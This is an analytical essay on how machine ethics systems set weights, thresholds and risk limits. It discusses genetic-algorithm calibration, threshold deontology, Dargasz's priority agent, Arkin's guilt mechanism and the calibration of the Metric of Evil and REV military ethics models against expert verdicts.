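The verdict changes from eating the cake to giving it away, even though the default weights stay the same. Either new fact alone produces a tie, and both together require giving the cake away.

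This structure can represent much of what Dancy and Kagan describe. The fact that inequality arose only from adding people could undercut inequality as a reason against A+. The fact that the man by the pit is a murderer could undercut the special objection to killing him. Reversals are harder to represent, because no modifier can push a weight below zero or turn a reason for an act into a reason against it. To handle the bully, a designer would have to undercut his pleasure as a reason in favour and add a separate reason against enjoying cruelty.

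Alcaraz and colleagues deliberately take a moderate position, on which every reason has a default weight and modifiers explain every departure from that weight. A more thorough holist would deny that reasons have default weights, or that anyone could list all the modifiers in advance. Alcaraz and colleagues can't use their model to refute that view, because it takes the list of considerations and the links between them as given.

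It also needs more numbers. Deciding what to do with one piece of cake takes seven, and all seven could be criticized as arbitrary. The release has a weight of 3, but an undercutter with any positive weight removes the promise completely, so 0.1 would give the same verdict. This means we can't work out the release's weight from the verdicts in this example. Its size would matter only if something else could weaken the release, such as evidence that your mother gave it under pressure.

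### Recovering weights from verdicts

A designer can calibrate the default weights instead of choosing them herself. Alcaraz and colleagues do this with a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. Each candidate solution is a complete list of default weights, one for every consideration. The algorithm starts with ten candidates, in which every weight is 2.5 on a range from 0 to 5. It then repeats four steps:

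1. It scores each candidate by counting the training cases in which the candidate's weights give the known verdict.
2. It favours the candidates with the highest scores when it forms the next generation.
3. It replaces 40 per cent of the candidates with new ones, made by joining the first part of one parent's list to the second part of another's.
4. It picks one weight at random in a candidate and replaces it with a random number between 0 and 5.

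The random replacements let the search escape a set of weights that is better than its near neighbours but worse than some more distant set. The algorithm stops when it finds weights that fit every training case or after a fixed number of rounds (100 in the experiments).

In Ana's case, many beneficence weights fit both of the ethicist's verdicts when fidelity is held at 5, so the weight the algorithm returned would depend on chance.

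To test the method, Alcaraz and colleagues drew 500 of their artificial cases with hidden weights from one large random network of considerations. The algorithm learned weights from 200 of the cases, and the researchers tested those weights on the other 300. With 50 considerations in the network, the learned weights gave the right verdict in about 90 per cent of the test cases. With 100 considerations, accuracy was still well above 80 per cent.

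Alcaraz and colleagues also compared the additive function with three others, in which amplifiers and attenuators multiply or divide a reason's weight. They generated verdicts with each of the four functions and used all four to fit weights to each set of verdicts, which made sixteen combinations. Accuracy varied little, from 90.3 to 95.7 per cent. The additive function did worst on verdicts it had generated. They conclude that the additive function may be a poor fit for moral learning and that the other three do about equally well.

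If several functions predict the verdicts about equally well, a designer who wants good predictions needn't worry much about which to use, but she can't tell from the verdicts which one is correct. The experiments also measured how often the verdicts matched, not how close the fitted weights came to the hidden ones. A high score is therefore weak evidence that any particular weight is right.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced each case's verdict in the training data with a random one, with a probability of between 10 and 40 per cent. Accuracy stayed between about 90 and 95 per cent, although they had expected it to fall quickly. This is encouraging for a designer whose ethicists make occasional slips, because random errors tend to cancel out. Biases that the ethicists share do not, so if they all overrate promises, the algorithm will learn to do the same.

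All the data in these experiments were synthetic and came from the same kind of model that the algorithm was fitting. A verdict counted as correct because a weighted formula had produced it. The results therefore show that the algorithm can recover most verdicts when such a formula generates them and someone has already identified the relevant considerations and their links. They provide no evidence that moral truth, or even the judgement of ethicists, follows such a formula. Alcaraz and colleagues say that the system is not ready for real use and that nobody has tested it on real-world data.

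### Whether exact weights matter

Some research on prediction suggests that designers may be worrying too much about exact weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) tried to predict how teachers would later rate psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. He used three inputs, which were an entrance test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college. Predictions from statistically fitted weights had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The admissions committee's own judgements had a correlation of only 0.19, although Dawes could make that comparison for just 23 of the 111 students. When he put the three inputs on a standard scale and weighted them equally, the correlation was 0.48.

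Equal weights can do better than fitted ones because fitted weights also reflect chance features of the sample. Dawes reports that fitted weights begin to do better only with 15 or 20 observations for every input. By that rule of thumb, a designer would need more than 400 expert verdicts to fit the twenty-seven weights of the Metric of Evil. In an earlier talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes reported several situations in which random weights did better than human judges, provided each weight had the right sign.

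His explanation is that people are good at choosing relevant information but bad at combining it. In one study he cites, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical model based on the features they had coded did predict survival. An ethicist might similarly be better at listing what matters in Ana's case than at weighing it. If so, a designer could take the considerations from the ethicist and weight them equally.

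There are several problems with applying this result to ethics. Dawes could compare each method with an outcome that didn't depend on the method, such as a rating or a length of survival. We have no such outcome for checking whether Ana should have kept her promise. Dawes does recommend simple weighting even when the outcome can't be measured, such as whether students will eventually fulfil their professional potential, but his evidence that it works comes from cases with measurable outcomes.

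Linear models also work well only if a higher score on each input predicts a better outcome regardless of the other inputs. Test scores and grades plausibly behave this way. Holists deny that moral considerations always do, and the bully's pleasure is a simple counterexample if it makes his act worse.

Even when that condition holds, the effect of the weights depends on how closely the inputs agree. Suppose there are two inputs on a standard scale, with a correlation of r between them. One program gives them weights of 3 and 1, and another weights them equally. The correlation between the two programs' totals is

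4(1 + r) ÷ √((10 + 6r)(2 + 2r))

| Correlation between the two inputs | Correlation between the two programs' totals |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 |
| −0.9 | 0.42 |

If students with good grades also tend to have good test scores, the two programs will rank them almost identically. The more grades and test scores conflict, the more the rankings will differ.

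Moral dilemmas fall at or below the bottom of this table. If one option were better on every consideration, nobody would need a program to choose it. In a dilemma with two options and two considerations, each consideration favours a different option, so the correlation between the two considerations' scores is −1. If the designer standardises the scores within the case and weights them equally, the options always tie.

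Equal weights can still do reasonably well on fixed scales. Suppose that Ana's correct weights are 5 for fidelity and 4 for beneficence. She should then help any stranger who faces more than five hours of pain, while with equal weights she would help anyone who faces more than four. The answers differ only for strangers who face between four and five hours. But if the correct weights were 5 and 1, she should keep her promise unless the stranger faced more than twenty hours of pain, and equal weights would give the wrong answer for everyone between four and twenty hours. So a designer may not need exact weights, but she does need roughly the right ratio, which she can't get from Dawes's result. Fitted weights also clearly beat equal ones in the artificial cases that Alcaraz and colleagues generated.

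### Weighting facts instead of principles

Another way to avoid choosing moral weights is to attach numbers only to facts. Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) do this in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, giving the ethical principles no weights in advance. Their program builds arguments from principles, facts and rules, then looks for sets of arguments that can be accepted together.

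In an example from Baldi and colleagues, a care robot has to decide whether to give medication to a patient who refuses it. Beneficence and the risk to her health support giving it, while autonomy and her refusal support withholding it. The risk has a weight of 0.7 and the refusal 0.9, which the program enters as 7 and 9. An argument is only as strong as the weakest fact it relies on, so giving the medication gets 7 and withholding it gets 9. The program can accept either principle alone, or both together at an "inconsistency cost" of 7. Baldi and colleagues interpret the result as a slight recommendation not to give the medication, which a human operator may override.

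The weight for risk is meant to come from a separate module, which calculates a level of risk from ratings of the patient's condition. The module uses fuzzy logic, a method for reasoning with vague terms such as "severe". In the worked example, however, the researchers assume that it returns 0.7 for a patient whose physical condition rates 0.9 for severity and whose loss of mental capacity rates 0.8. Earlier in the article, they give a risk of 95 per cent for a patient with the same two ratings. At that figure, giving the medication would score 9.5 against 9, and the recommendation would reverse. The researchers also assume the weight for the refusal, and the article does not explain why great reluctance should count as 0.9.

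In Ana's formula, these numbers would be scores, since they describe how far a fact holds in a particular case. Comparing 7 with 9 still involves a moral judgement, because it treats a point of risk to health as equal to a point of reluctance. If health risks counted one and a half times as much, the total for giving the medication would be higher, at 10.5 to 9. The program has no explicit weights for autonomy and beneficence, but its recommendation depends on weighting them equally.

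## Thresholds at which the verdict changes

After a designer has set the scales and weights, the program still needs at least one cut-off to turn its totals into a verdict. In the first version of Ana's formula, the cut-off was a lead of zero. Many programs have other cut-offs that serve different purposes.

One threshold is the point at which a prohibition no longer applies, such as the number of lives that killing an innocent person must save to be permissible. A risk limit might stop a program from choosing any act with more than a 5 per cent chance of killing someone. A band of equality, which the Metric of Evil has, treats two options as equally good when their totals are close. A label cutoff turns a score into a word, so a program might label an act "wrong" at −0.3 and "grey" at −0.1.

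Bands of equality are probably the easiest to justify. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* notes that it would be odd for a negligible difference in moral support to rule out an option that suits a system's goals much better. If Ana's designer knows that her totals can be off by three points, she has good reason to ignore smaller leads. But bands can also have odd effects. With a band of three points, totals of 10 and 12 count as equal, and so do 12 and 14, but 14 beats 10.

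### Prohibitions that give way

Philosophers have argued most about the point at which consequences override a prohibition. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as murder and torture, are wrong because of the kind of act they are, even when they would produce better results. Absolutists think nothing can justify such acts. Threshold deontologists think the prohibition holds until the consequences of obeying it become bad enough.

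The legal philosopher Michael Moore took the second position in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), which discusses an Israeli commission's report on the interrogation of terrorist suspects. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) summarises his view as follows. One may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but if enough people are at risk, doing so becomes permissible and perhaps obligatory. Preventing horrible outcomes counts for more in this view than making people better off. A program based on it would therefore have to specify which consequences count towards the threshold, as well as where the threshold lies.

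Supporters of moderate deontology usually set the threshold very high. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, quotes a later passage in which Moore says that almost none of an interrogator's real decisions would reach the threshold for torturing an innocent person. Thomas Nagel, also quoted by Cook, suggests that one may deliberately kill an innocent person only to prevent some very large evil, "say the deaths of fifty innocent people". Cook argues that a theory with low thresholds would not count as deontological, because it would give consequences too much weight. This is a reason to reject a threshold of two deaths, but it doesn't help in choosing between fifty and sixty.

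### Why fifty and not forty-nine

Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, argues that nobody can defend any particular threshold. He imagines terrorists who will kill a hostage unless you murder somebody else. Most threshold deontologists would say that you must refuse. If the terrorists instead threaten to blow up a plane with 400 people on board, the same deontologists would say that you may commit the murder. Ellis asks where between 1 and 400 the murder becomes right, and sets out four claims that a threshold deontologist seems to accept:

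1. There is some number of lives, n, at which the murder stops being wrong and becomes right.
2. Any way of specifying n is arbitrary.
3. The number n marks the line between right and wrong.
4. The line between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

These claims can't all be true. The third only defines n, so a defender has to reject one of the others or accept the contradiction. Ellis thinks threshold deontologists can't reject the fourth, because on their view the murder becomes right when the consequences of refusing are bad enough. If somebody could set the threshold anywhere, the badness of the consequences would not be what made the murder right.

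The argument therefore depends heavily on the second claim. Ellis grants that ten deaths are far worse than two, but replies that this doesn't justify setting the threshold at ten rather than at some other number. He thinks no better defence of the threshold is available, because the two considerations being weighed are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. Murder is supposed to be wrong in itself, regardless of its consequences, while the reason for committing it is entirely about its consequences.

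He contrasts this with speeding. People disagree about when a driver may break the speed limit to get a heart attack patient to hospital, but they know what is relevant, because the speed limit and the rush to hospital are both meant to prevent death and injury. In the murder case, they don't even know what would settle the disagreement.

If Ellis is right about incommensurability, the problem applies to weights as well as thresholds. Ana's promise also binds her for a reason unrelated to the stranger's pain, so the ratio between her two weights would be just as hard to defend. But anyone who is confident that you must not murder one person to save one, and that you may do so to save 400, has already compared the two considerations in those cases. This suggests that they can be compared roughly, though perhaps not precisely enough to separate 49 from 50. Ellis could answer that confidence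 in the two verdicts does not explain how the comparison works.

### Just below and just above the line

Suppose a program uses Nagel's figure and decides purely by consequences once fifty lives are at stake. It forbids killing one person to save 49 but allows killing 49 people to save fifty, because that leaves one more person alive. *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* quotes Alexander's complaint that the theory treats those who could be sacrificed as "expendable resources" once the threshold is reached, and answers that the constraint against killing still applies above the threshold. A designer can implement this by requiring fifty lives saved for every person killed, so that killing 49 people would require saving 2,450.

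The threshold of 50 is still odd even with this repair. If terrorists are holding 49 hostages, the hostages have a reason to hope that the terrorists capture one more, because it is permissible to kill an innocent person to save them only if there are at least 50.

Every rule that counts lives has a number at which its verdict changes, but a program that uses a weight behaves differently near that number from one that uses a switch. If a program subtracts 50 points for killing and adds one point for each life saved, killing to save 51 people comes out one point ahead. The program can report that the case is close, and a small error in the weight would not matter much. A program with a switch at 50 treats the killing as absolutely forbidden if it saves 49 people and clearly right if it saves 50, and its output doesn't show that the case was close.

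### Can anyone defend the line?

In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Hurd (2018) summarizes Alexander's worry that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary", added only to save a theory from counterexamples. She thinks whether this is fair depends on the more basic question of how to understand deontology. Other defenders try to explain the threshold itself.

Some argue that a wise person can use judgement to weigh everything relevant and reach a sound decision without a formula. Ellis calls this "little more than bluff and rhetoric", because judgement needs considerations to weigh, and nobody has said which ones favour one threshold over another. Designers who calibrate a threshold to expert verdicts rely on this argument. If Ellis is right, an ethicist who accepts the murder at 50 and rejects it at 49 has given the designer no reason to trust 50 as the threshold.

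Another reply is that the exact threshold exists but we don't know where it is. Ellis finds this hard to believe, though not contradictory. If the threshold were 27, we would have to have missed some morally relevant fact about 27 deaths, and we already seem to know everything relevant about the difference between 26 deaths and 27. Even if the reply is true, it doesn't give a designer a number. She could spread her confidence evenly over every threshold from 1 to 100, so that saving 50 people would have a 50 per cent chance of being enough. But she would still have to decide how high that chance must be before the program recommends a killing. If she requires 90 per cent, the working threshold is 90 lives.

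A defender can also reject Ellis's first claim by saying the threshold is vague. One grain of sand is not a heap and a million grains can be, but no particular grain makes the difference. Similarly, murder might be clearly wrong to save one person and clearly right to save 400, with no exact number at which the verdict changes. This seems to describe most people's opinions naturally, but a program still has to return a verdict when the number is 50.

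The designer could have the algorithm answer "unclear" between, say, 20 and 200 lives and refer those cases to a person. This range has sharp endpoints too, but misplacing one does less damage than misplacing a single threshold, because usually a person just reviews a case unnecessarily.

Cook proposes a different kind of range. With illustrative numbers, he suggests that killing one person might be wrong to save fewer than fifty lives, optional between fifty and a hundred, and obligatory above a hundred. He anticipates the objection that this replaces one mysterious line with two, and answers that the edges follow common-sense intuitions, which become unclear at the bottom of the range and clear again at the top. He would locate the thresholds by a democratic appeal to those intuitions. That would give a designer a reason for her numbers if it makes sense to pool people's intuitions, which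 Cook admits probably vary a good deal. A designer would also need to distinguish "optional" from "unclear", because a program that classifies the killing as optional may go ahead with it.

Thresholds can also vary with the harm. Cook thinks that most people would allow a lie to save a few lives but not a murder. The legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina, who add moral constraints to cost-benefit analysis, use threshold functions for this purpose. A simple one allows a harmful act when

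B ≥ K + m × H

where B is the number of lives saved, H is the harm done, measured in deaths, K is a fixed hurdle and m is a multiplier. The table compares two sets of invented values, and counts a broken arm as a hundredth of a death.

| Harm done | Lives required if K = 0 and m = 50 | Lives required if K = 40 and m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking one person's arm | 1 | 41 |
| Killing one person | 50 | 50 |
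| Killing two people | 100 | 60 |

Both functions give Nagel's figure for a single killing. But the second would forbid breaking someone's arm to save forty people. That is absurd, so the designer has a good reason to reject a large fixed hurdle that applies to every harm. She has no similar reason to choose a multiplier of 50 over one of 49.

Making the change gradual doesn't remove the choice either. Suppose the program rates how permissible it is to kill one person to save n others on a scale from 0 to 1, using the curve

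p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(n − 50)/s))

The rating is 0.5 at fifty lives, and a larger s gives the curve a gentler slope. No single life now makes a dramatic difference to the rating, but the program must still either recommend the killing or not. If it requires a rating of 0.7, the killing becomes permissible at 55 lives when s is 5 and at 67 when s is 20. The designer now has to choose the midpoint, the slope and the required rating instead of a single number.

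The most practical defence of a threshold is that some line is necessary, as with the voting age. A fixed threshold in a program lets people predict its verdicts and stops its operators from adjusting the line to suit themselves. Ellis would say that this concedes his point, because the threshold now depends on considerations such as predictability, when it was supposed to depend on how bad the consequences are. A threshold deontologist should take that objection seriously, but a designer can more easily accept it, as long as she presents the number as a policy rather than a discovery about when murder becomes right.

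### Limits on risk

The cases so far assume that the outcome of each act is known. In practice, almost any act, even driving a stranger to a clinic, has some chance of killing an innocent person. A program that refused every act with this risk could do almost nothing, but if it refused only acts that were certain to kill, it would rarely refuse anything. The obvious compromise is to refuse acts whose risk of killing an innocent person exceeds a set limit. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006 that this kind of uncertainty creates serious trouble for absolutist moral theories.

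Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, and a delivery robot is considering twenty trips, each with an independent 4 per cent chance of killing someone. Every trip passes. But the chance that at least one of them kills someone is

1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56

or 56 per cent. Two trips are already enough to break the limit, since together they carry a risk of 7.8 per cent. The program therefore approves each trip when it considers them one at a time, and rejects the same trips when it considers them as a single plan.

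The designer could apply the limit to the total risk, but then she has to decide which acts to add up. Keeping the total risk below 5 per cent requires a risk per trip of less than about 0.26 per cent for twenty trips, or about 0.005 per cent for a thousand. A limit that covers a whole fleet over its working life could stop every robot from moving, while a limit that resets each morning allows the risk to build up over the year.

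Alternatively, she can drop the limit and multiply the probability of each death by a large weight. Twenty trips then carry twenty times the penalty of one, however the program groups them, and a trip that delivers urgent medicine can justify more risk than one that delivers a pizza. But a large enough benefit can then outweigh the prohibition on killing, which is what the absolutist wanted to avoid.

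### Absolute priority

Some designers try to avoid thresholds by ranking the duties. The program compares the options on the most important duty first and uses the next duty only to break a tie. If preventing deaths ranks above keeping promises, no number of kept promises can make up for a death, so nobody has to say how many would be enough.

Giving one duty strict priority over another in a weighted sum usually requires an infinite weight. If the higher duty has a weight of W and the lower one a weight of 1, a difference of d on the higher duty decides the verdict only if W × d is greater than the difference on the lower duty. For any finite W, a small enough d will be outweighed. A finite weight is enough if the program uses a few fixed grades. If all scores are whole numbers from −2 to +2, the smallest nonzero difference on the higher duty is 1 and the largest difference on the lower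 duty is 4, so a weight of 5 has the same effect as an infinite one.

The difficulty returns when outcomes are uncertain, because probabilities can be arbitrarily small. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* describes a hospital robot that answers patients' calls without knowing whether they want a glass of water or need resuscitation. If saving lives has infinite weight, the slightest chance of an emergency outweighs everything else, including the robot's need to recharge. The framework also allows finite weights, but its designers accept that with these they can't guarantee the robot will attempt a rescue whenever there is the smallest hope. A designer who wants a usable robot that still ranks saving lives above everything else has to set a risk limit again, so that the robot ignores very small probabilities.

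Dargasz built an agent that uses strict priority, and her tests show the drawbacks of this approach. The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It learns two duties, to rescue people who have fallen into the water and not to push anyone off the bridge, and it learns that rescue comes first. In one test it saved every drowning person, but consistently knocked someone off the bridge on the way. A rival agent, trained to maximise a combined reward, waited for the bridge to clear and saved everyone without pushing anybody. Dargasz replies that the rival had learned how long people took to drown in that simulation, which would not help it elsewhere. But in another test, in which a person in the water had a 30 per cent chance of drowning at every step, her agent still put rescue first even though it usually arrived too late. She accepts that such odds should arguably affect what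 it does.

### Thresholds in working systems and designs

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, designed a control system for armed robots in the late 2000s that kept a running total called guilt, which rose when an attack did more harm than the robot predicted. As the total passed a series of levels, the system disabled more of the robot's weapons. This makes sense, since a robot that has just underestimated civilian casualties may do so again. But that reason isn't enough to determine how many unexpected casualties should disable a given weapon, which people have to decide in advance. Data on how often one bad prediction follows another would help, but people would still have to decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable.

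A more recent system uses label cuts. Aijaz, Batra and colleagues, in *Moral Compass*, a paper from 2025, score an act by a weighted sum of its consequences, the ethical principles it upholds or violates, and the agent's intention. Their method, Context-Sensitive Thresholding, then labels the act right, wrong or grey. The grey area runs from −t to +t, where

t = domain default + standard deviation of the three weighted contributions

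The researchers set defaults for 17 domains in consultation with ethicists. The grey area is narrow for fields with well-documented rules, such as bioethics, and wider for less regulated ones, such as AI ethics.

They illustrate the method with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. They treat this as medical ethics, with a default threshold of 0.2. Sacrificing the one person scores −0.23. In their discussion, they compare that score with the default, which would make the act wrong, but in their results table they use an adjusted threshold of 0.2585 and label the act grey. Sacrificing the five scores −0.59 against an adjusted threshold of 0.3955, so it is wrong. With a default of 0.4, sacrificing the five would also have been grey.

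More strangely, the adjustment can make an act with one extreme harm grey when an act with several mild harms and the same score is wrong. Suppose the three weights are 0.3 each and the default threshold is 0.2. An act that is mildly bad in all three respects, contributing −0.1 each time, scores −0.3. Its contributions don't vary, so the threshold stays at 0.2 and the act is wrong. An act that is as bad as possible in one respect and neutral in the other two also scores −0.3, but its contributions vary, so the threshold rises to about 0.37 and the act is grey. Aijaz and colleagues intend extreme values to widen the grey area, but they give no argument that one extreme harm makes an act more ambiguous than several mild ones.

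The ethicists' involvement lends some support to the defaults, though the paper does not explain how they arrived at particular values. To evaluate the dataset, eight ethicists reviewed the summaries, the extracted features and the scores for 32 cases, but the researchers did not test whether the thresholds put the right acts in the grey area.

Dargasz suggests two ways to make her agent sensitive to the odds of a successful rescue. In one, the agent counts as fulfilling its duty to rescue if its expected reward for the rescue is above a threshold. It could then wait for the bridge to clear, as long as the expected reward stayed above the threshold. But it would give only the two duties as its reasons and not mention the threshold, so onlookers would not know how much delay it treated as acceptable.

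The other proposal includes the threshold in the agent's reasons. The agent prioritizes not pushing anyone if some action avoids pushing and still offers a good enough expected reward for the rescue. Otherwise, it prioritizes the rescue. Anyone who asks why the agent waited can then see the threshold and dispute it. Both proposals may need a further threshold, because if the agent learns to estimate which actions are safe, someone must decide how safe an action has to be.

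Dargasz calls these numbers "ethical hyper-parameters". She thinks the moral judge, who is meant to teach them to the agent through feedback, should also be free to have no threshold. She has not built this part, and her experiments used programmed rules in place of the judge, so there is no evidence yet about which values such feedback would produce. The judge could not sensibly choose the number directly, because expected reward is measured in units that the programmer invented, and doubling all the rewards would double the threshold. Instead, the judge would have to say in particular cases whether the agent should have waited. Each answer would narrow the range of thresholds that fit, just as the ethicist's verdicts narrowed the range for Ana's weight.

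## Fitting the numbers to expert verdicts in two military models

Dargasz's moral judge would settle a threshold by giving verdicts on particular cases. The team behind the Metric of Evil had already used verdicts to set every parameter in a formula, and some of its members later did the same for a model built to replace it. They published enough detail about both calibrations for a reader to work out which numbers the verdicts supported.

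### Thirty-five experts and four historical cases

The team recruited 35 experts to calibrate the Metric of Evil. Twenty were Army officers, non-commissioned officers or Army civilians. The other fifteen were religious professionals or professors of psychology, philosophy, history or political science. According to Reed and Jones, each expert received a packet of information and statistics on two of four historical cases. The four included the Warsaw Uprising of 1944, the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 and Operation Enduring Freedom, the American campaign in Afghanistan.

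The experts compared pairs of actions on a five-point scale from "much more evil" to "much less evil". Some pairs came from a single case, such as the actions of the United States and the Taliban in Afghanistan. Others came from different cases, so an expert might compare the actions of the Cuban communists at the Bay of Pigs with those of the Americans in Afghanistan.

The team then fitted the parameters in four steps:

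1. It chose starting weights by a modified Delphi procedure. In a standard Delphi procedure, the members of a panel make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own.
2. It ran the model on the pairs the experts had judged, with a band of equality because the team thought the exact totals were artificially precise.
3. It counted how often the model and an expert leaned the same way, and divided by the number of comparisons. "More evil" and "much more evil" counted as the same answer.
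4. It adjusted the parameters a little at a time until no further adjustment raised the score.

A step-by-step search like this may stop before it finds the best weights because, unlike the genetic algorithm that Alcaraz and colleagues used, it makes no random jumps.

When the team kept every weight above zero, the best fit gave civilian deaths 30 per cent of the total weight, with D at 0.85. When it allowed weights of zero, agreement with the experts improved, D dropped to 0.5 and 24 of the 27 weights fell to zero. The remaining three were civilian deaths, with 90 per cent of the weight, captured or missing civilians, with 7 per cent, and captured or missing enemy soldiers, with 3 per cent.

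This would be a bizarre moral code, because wounding a thousand civilians or killing a thousand enemy soldiers adds nothing to the total, while capturing those soldiers does. Reed and Jones think the improved fit suggests that some of the consequences on the original list distort ethical judgements. But a search that can set weights to zero has every option the restricted search had, plus others, so it should fit at least as well regardless of what the experts care about. Some weights may be zero just because those harms rarely decided a comparison in these four cases.

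The University of Alabama in Huntsville's project page compares four models with 50 human raters, some of them non-experts, and 12 random raters. The best version of the Metric of Evil agreed with the experts about as often as the human raters did, and ranked slightly above the average for two of the three human groups. The Army's original model also performed very well once the team calibrated it, although it used different inputs. A good match therefore doesn't show which formula is right, as was also the case with the four functions that Alcaraz and colleagues compared.

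### Why the designers distrusted a good fit

The project page calls the result "highly satisfying", but Reed and colleagues were less satisfied when they looked back a few years later. They concluded that the calibrated model had in effect reduced the experts' judgement to the single question of whether somebody had directly intended to cause civilian casualties. They accepted that this might fit most people's intuitions about evil, but doubted that it covered everything people consider. One participant had asked how many casualties the defence of democracy, communism or a warlord's power could justify, but a model that counts casualties and buildings can't weigh lives against a cause.

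Reed and Jones had also warned that civilian deaths might dominate only because there were so few cases and experts. A later refit supports that suspicion. When the team recalibrated the same Metric of Evil formula on a new survey, with new cases and raters, civilian casualties accounted for 51 per cent of the model's valuation. Destroyed utilities on the friendly side, which had a weight of zero in the 90 per cent version, accounted for about 40 per cent, and intention mattered much less than before.

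Reed and Jones list further limitations that refitting the model would not remove. The model only ranks pairs of actions, so the higher-ranked action may still be impermissible. They suggest comparing plans with cases that experts agree are permissible or impermissible, if anyone can find such cases in military ethics. The model's verdicts also depend on the moral outlook of the people who supplied the data, and it ignores motives and political circumstances because these are hard to quantify.

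Some experts, especially those with a background in psychology or ethics, had trouble with the team's definition of evil, and some substituted their own. If two experts used different definitions, a weight fitted to both their answers may not measure how much a harm matters under either one.

Reed and Jones were especially worried about how people would use the output. The model gives no reasons for its verdicts, and its equations don't represent reasoning a commander could follow. Sceptical users would probably ignore it, while credulous ones would have nothing to check it against. One of the two had worked on software for managing hospital nurses, and found that users tended to treat a green or red signal as certain. The designers had no tested way to prevent this.

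### Choosing four principles

The replacement was the Relative Ethical Violation model, or REV, which Reed and colleagues published in 2016. It scores plans by the ethical principles they violate, where the Metric of Evil counted the damage they do. For two plans A and B, it calculates

V = Σ (v_B − v_A) × w

where v_A and v_B are how far each plan violates a principle, w is the principle's weight, and the sum runs over all the principles. A positive V means that B commits the weightier violations, so the model should recommend A. The article prints the rule the other way round, which is presumably a slip. If the software contained the same slip, the fitted order of the principles would be upside down, and the article doesn't break the answers down by scenario, so readers can't check.

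Reed and colleagues drew their principles from four sources: Ross's duties, a standard set of four principles of medical ethics, the US guide to the law of armed conflict, and the Catholic Catechism's account of just war. They gave each source a selection weight, used only to decide which principles to include. Ross's duties and the medical principles got 1 each, and the other two got 2 each because they deal specifically with war. A principle's score was the sum of the selection weights of the sources that contain it, and it needed more than 3 out of a possible 6 to enter the model.

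| Principle | Score as published | Score if every source counts once |
|---|---|---|
| Not harming civilians | 6 | 4 |
| Proportionality | 5 | 3 |
| Necessity | 4 | 2 |
| Prospect of success | 4 | 2 |
| Proper authority | 3 | 2 |
| Beneficence | 2 | 2 |
| Not harming combatants | 2 | 2 |
| Fidelity, gratitude, reparation, self-improvement | 1 each | 1 each |

The model includes the first four. Proportionality here forbids damage far greater than what the aggressor caused. Necessity requires that the action be militarily necessary and that peaceful attempts have failed. Prospect of success requires a reasonable chance of winning.

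The last column, which is not in the article, shows the scores without the doubled weight for the military sources. The maximum falls to 4, and only the principles on civilians and proportionality score more than half. Lowering the cut-off to include necessity and prospect of success would also admit authority, beneficence and the duty not to harm combatants. The extra weight for the military sources therefore decided which principles the experts' verdicts could support. Its exact size made no difference, because any factor above 1 selects the same four principles. Reed and colleagues needed only a reason to count the military sources more heavily, and they gave one. The cut-off is harder to defend, because proper authority scores exactly half the maximum and would have been included if the rule had been "at least half".

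### Six scenarios and 141 raters

Four principles make six pairs, and Reed and colleagues wrote one scenario for each pair. They based the scenarios on real events but disguised them, naming countries after randomly chosen colours. Each scenario has two plans, which violate different principles of the pair. The scenario in which Green has to retake the village is one of the six.

| Historical basis | One plan, and what it violates | The other plan, and what it violates |
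|---|---|---|
| US submarine campaign against Japan, 1945 | Stop the blockade (civilians) | Continue it (necessity) |
| Dispute over Kashmir | Ground assault (civilians) | Air strike (proportionality) |
| US operations in Afghanistan | Urban sweep (civilians) | Rural patrols (prospect of success) |
| Sinking of the *General Belgrano*, 1982 | Sink an escorting warship (necessity) | Sink a transport (proportionality) |
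| Battle of the Bulge, 1944–45 | Surrender unconditionally (necessity) | Counter-attack (prospect of success) |
| Seizure of the *Mayaguez*, 1975 | Launch a military rescue (proportionality) | Seize a ship and negotiate (prospect of success) |

Participants in an online survey chose between the plans or said that neither was preferable. They did not see which principle each plan was supposed to violate, and some of the labels are debatable. For example, surrendering is an odd case of violating a principle against unnecessary force. An expert who rejected surrender out of loyalty to his country would still count as ranking necessity above prospect of success.

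The team contacted more than 1,000 people directly and received 141 responses. Participants classified their own expertise. The 51 military experts had military training or experience. The 35 humanities experts held an advanced degree in a field such as philosophy, history or psychology, or worked as religious leaders, counsellors or social workers. These 86 experts set the standard for the calibration, and the other 55 participants served as a comparison. On average, participants took about 17.5 minutes to judge all six scenarios.

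### The search for the weights

To score a set of weights, the software split the 86 experts at random into two halves. It used one half as the standard and measured how well all the other raters agreed with it, including the other half, the non-experts, the models and 1,000 simulated raters that answered at random. It repeated this with at least 300 random splits and averaged the results.

The software first tried 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for each of the four weights, a total of 5⁴ = 625 combinations. It then made about 100 small random changes to the best combination, with 1,000 splits each time, and stopped when the improvements fell below 0.0001. The final weights were 1.00 for not harming civilians, 0.65 for necessity, 0.25 for proportionality and 0 for prospect of success.

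Reed and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called γ (gamma):

γ = (C − D) ÷ (C + D)

where C is the number of answers on which two raters agreed and D is the number on which they disagreed. (This D has nothing to do with the Diminishment Factor.) Two raters agreed if they favoured the same plan, however strongly, or if both answered "neither". Since C and D cover all the answers, the share that matched is (1 + γ) ÷ 2. The percentages below apply that conversion to the published values.

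| Rater | γ | Expert answers matched |
|---|---|---|
| REV, fitted weights | −0.065 | 46.8% |
| Metric of Evil, refitted | −0.244 | 37.8% |
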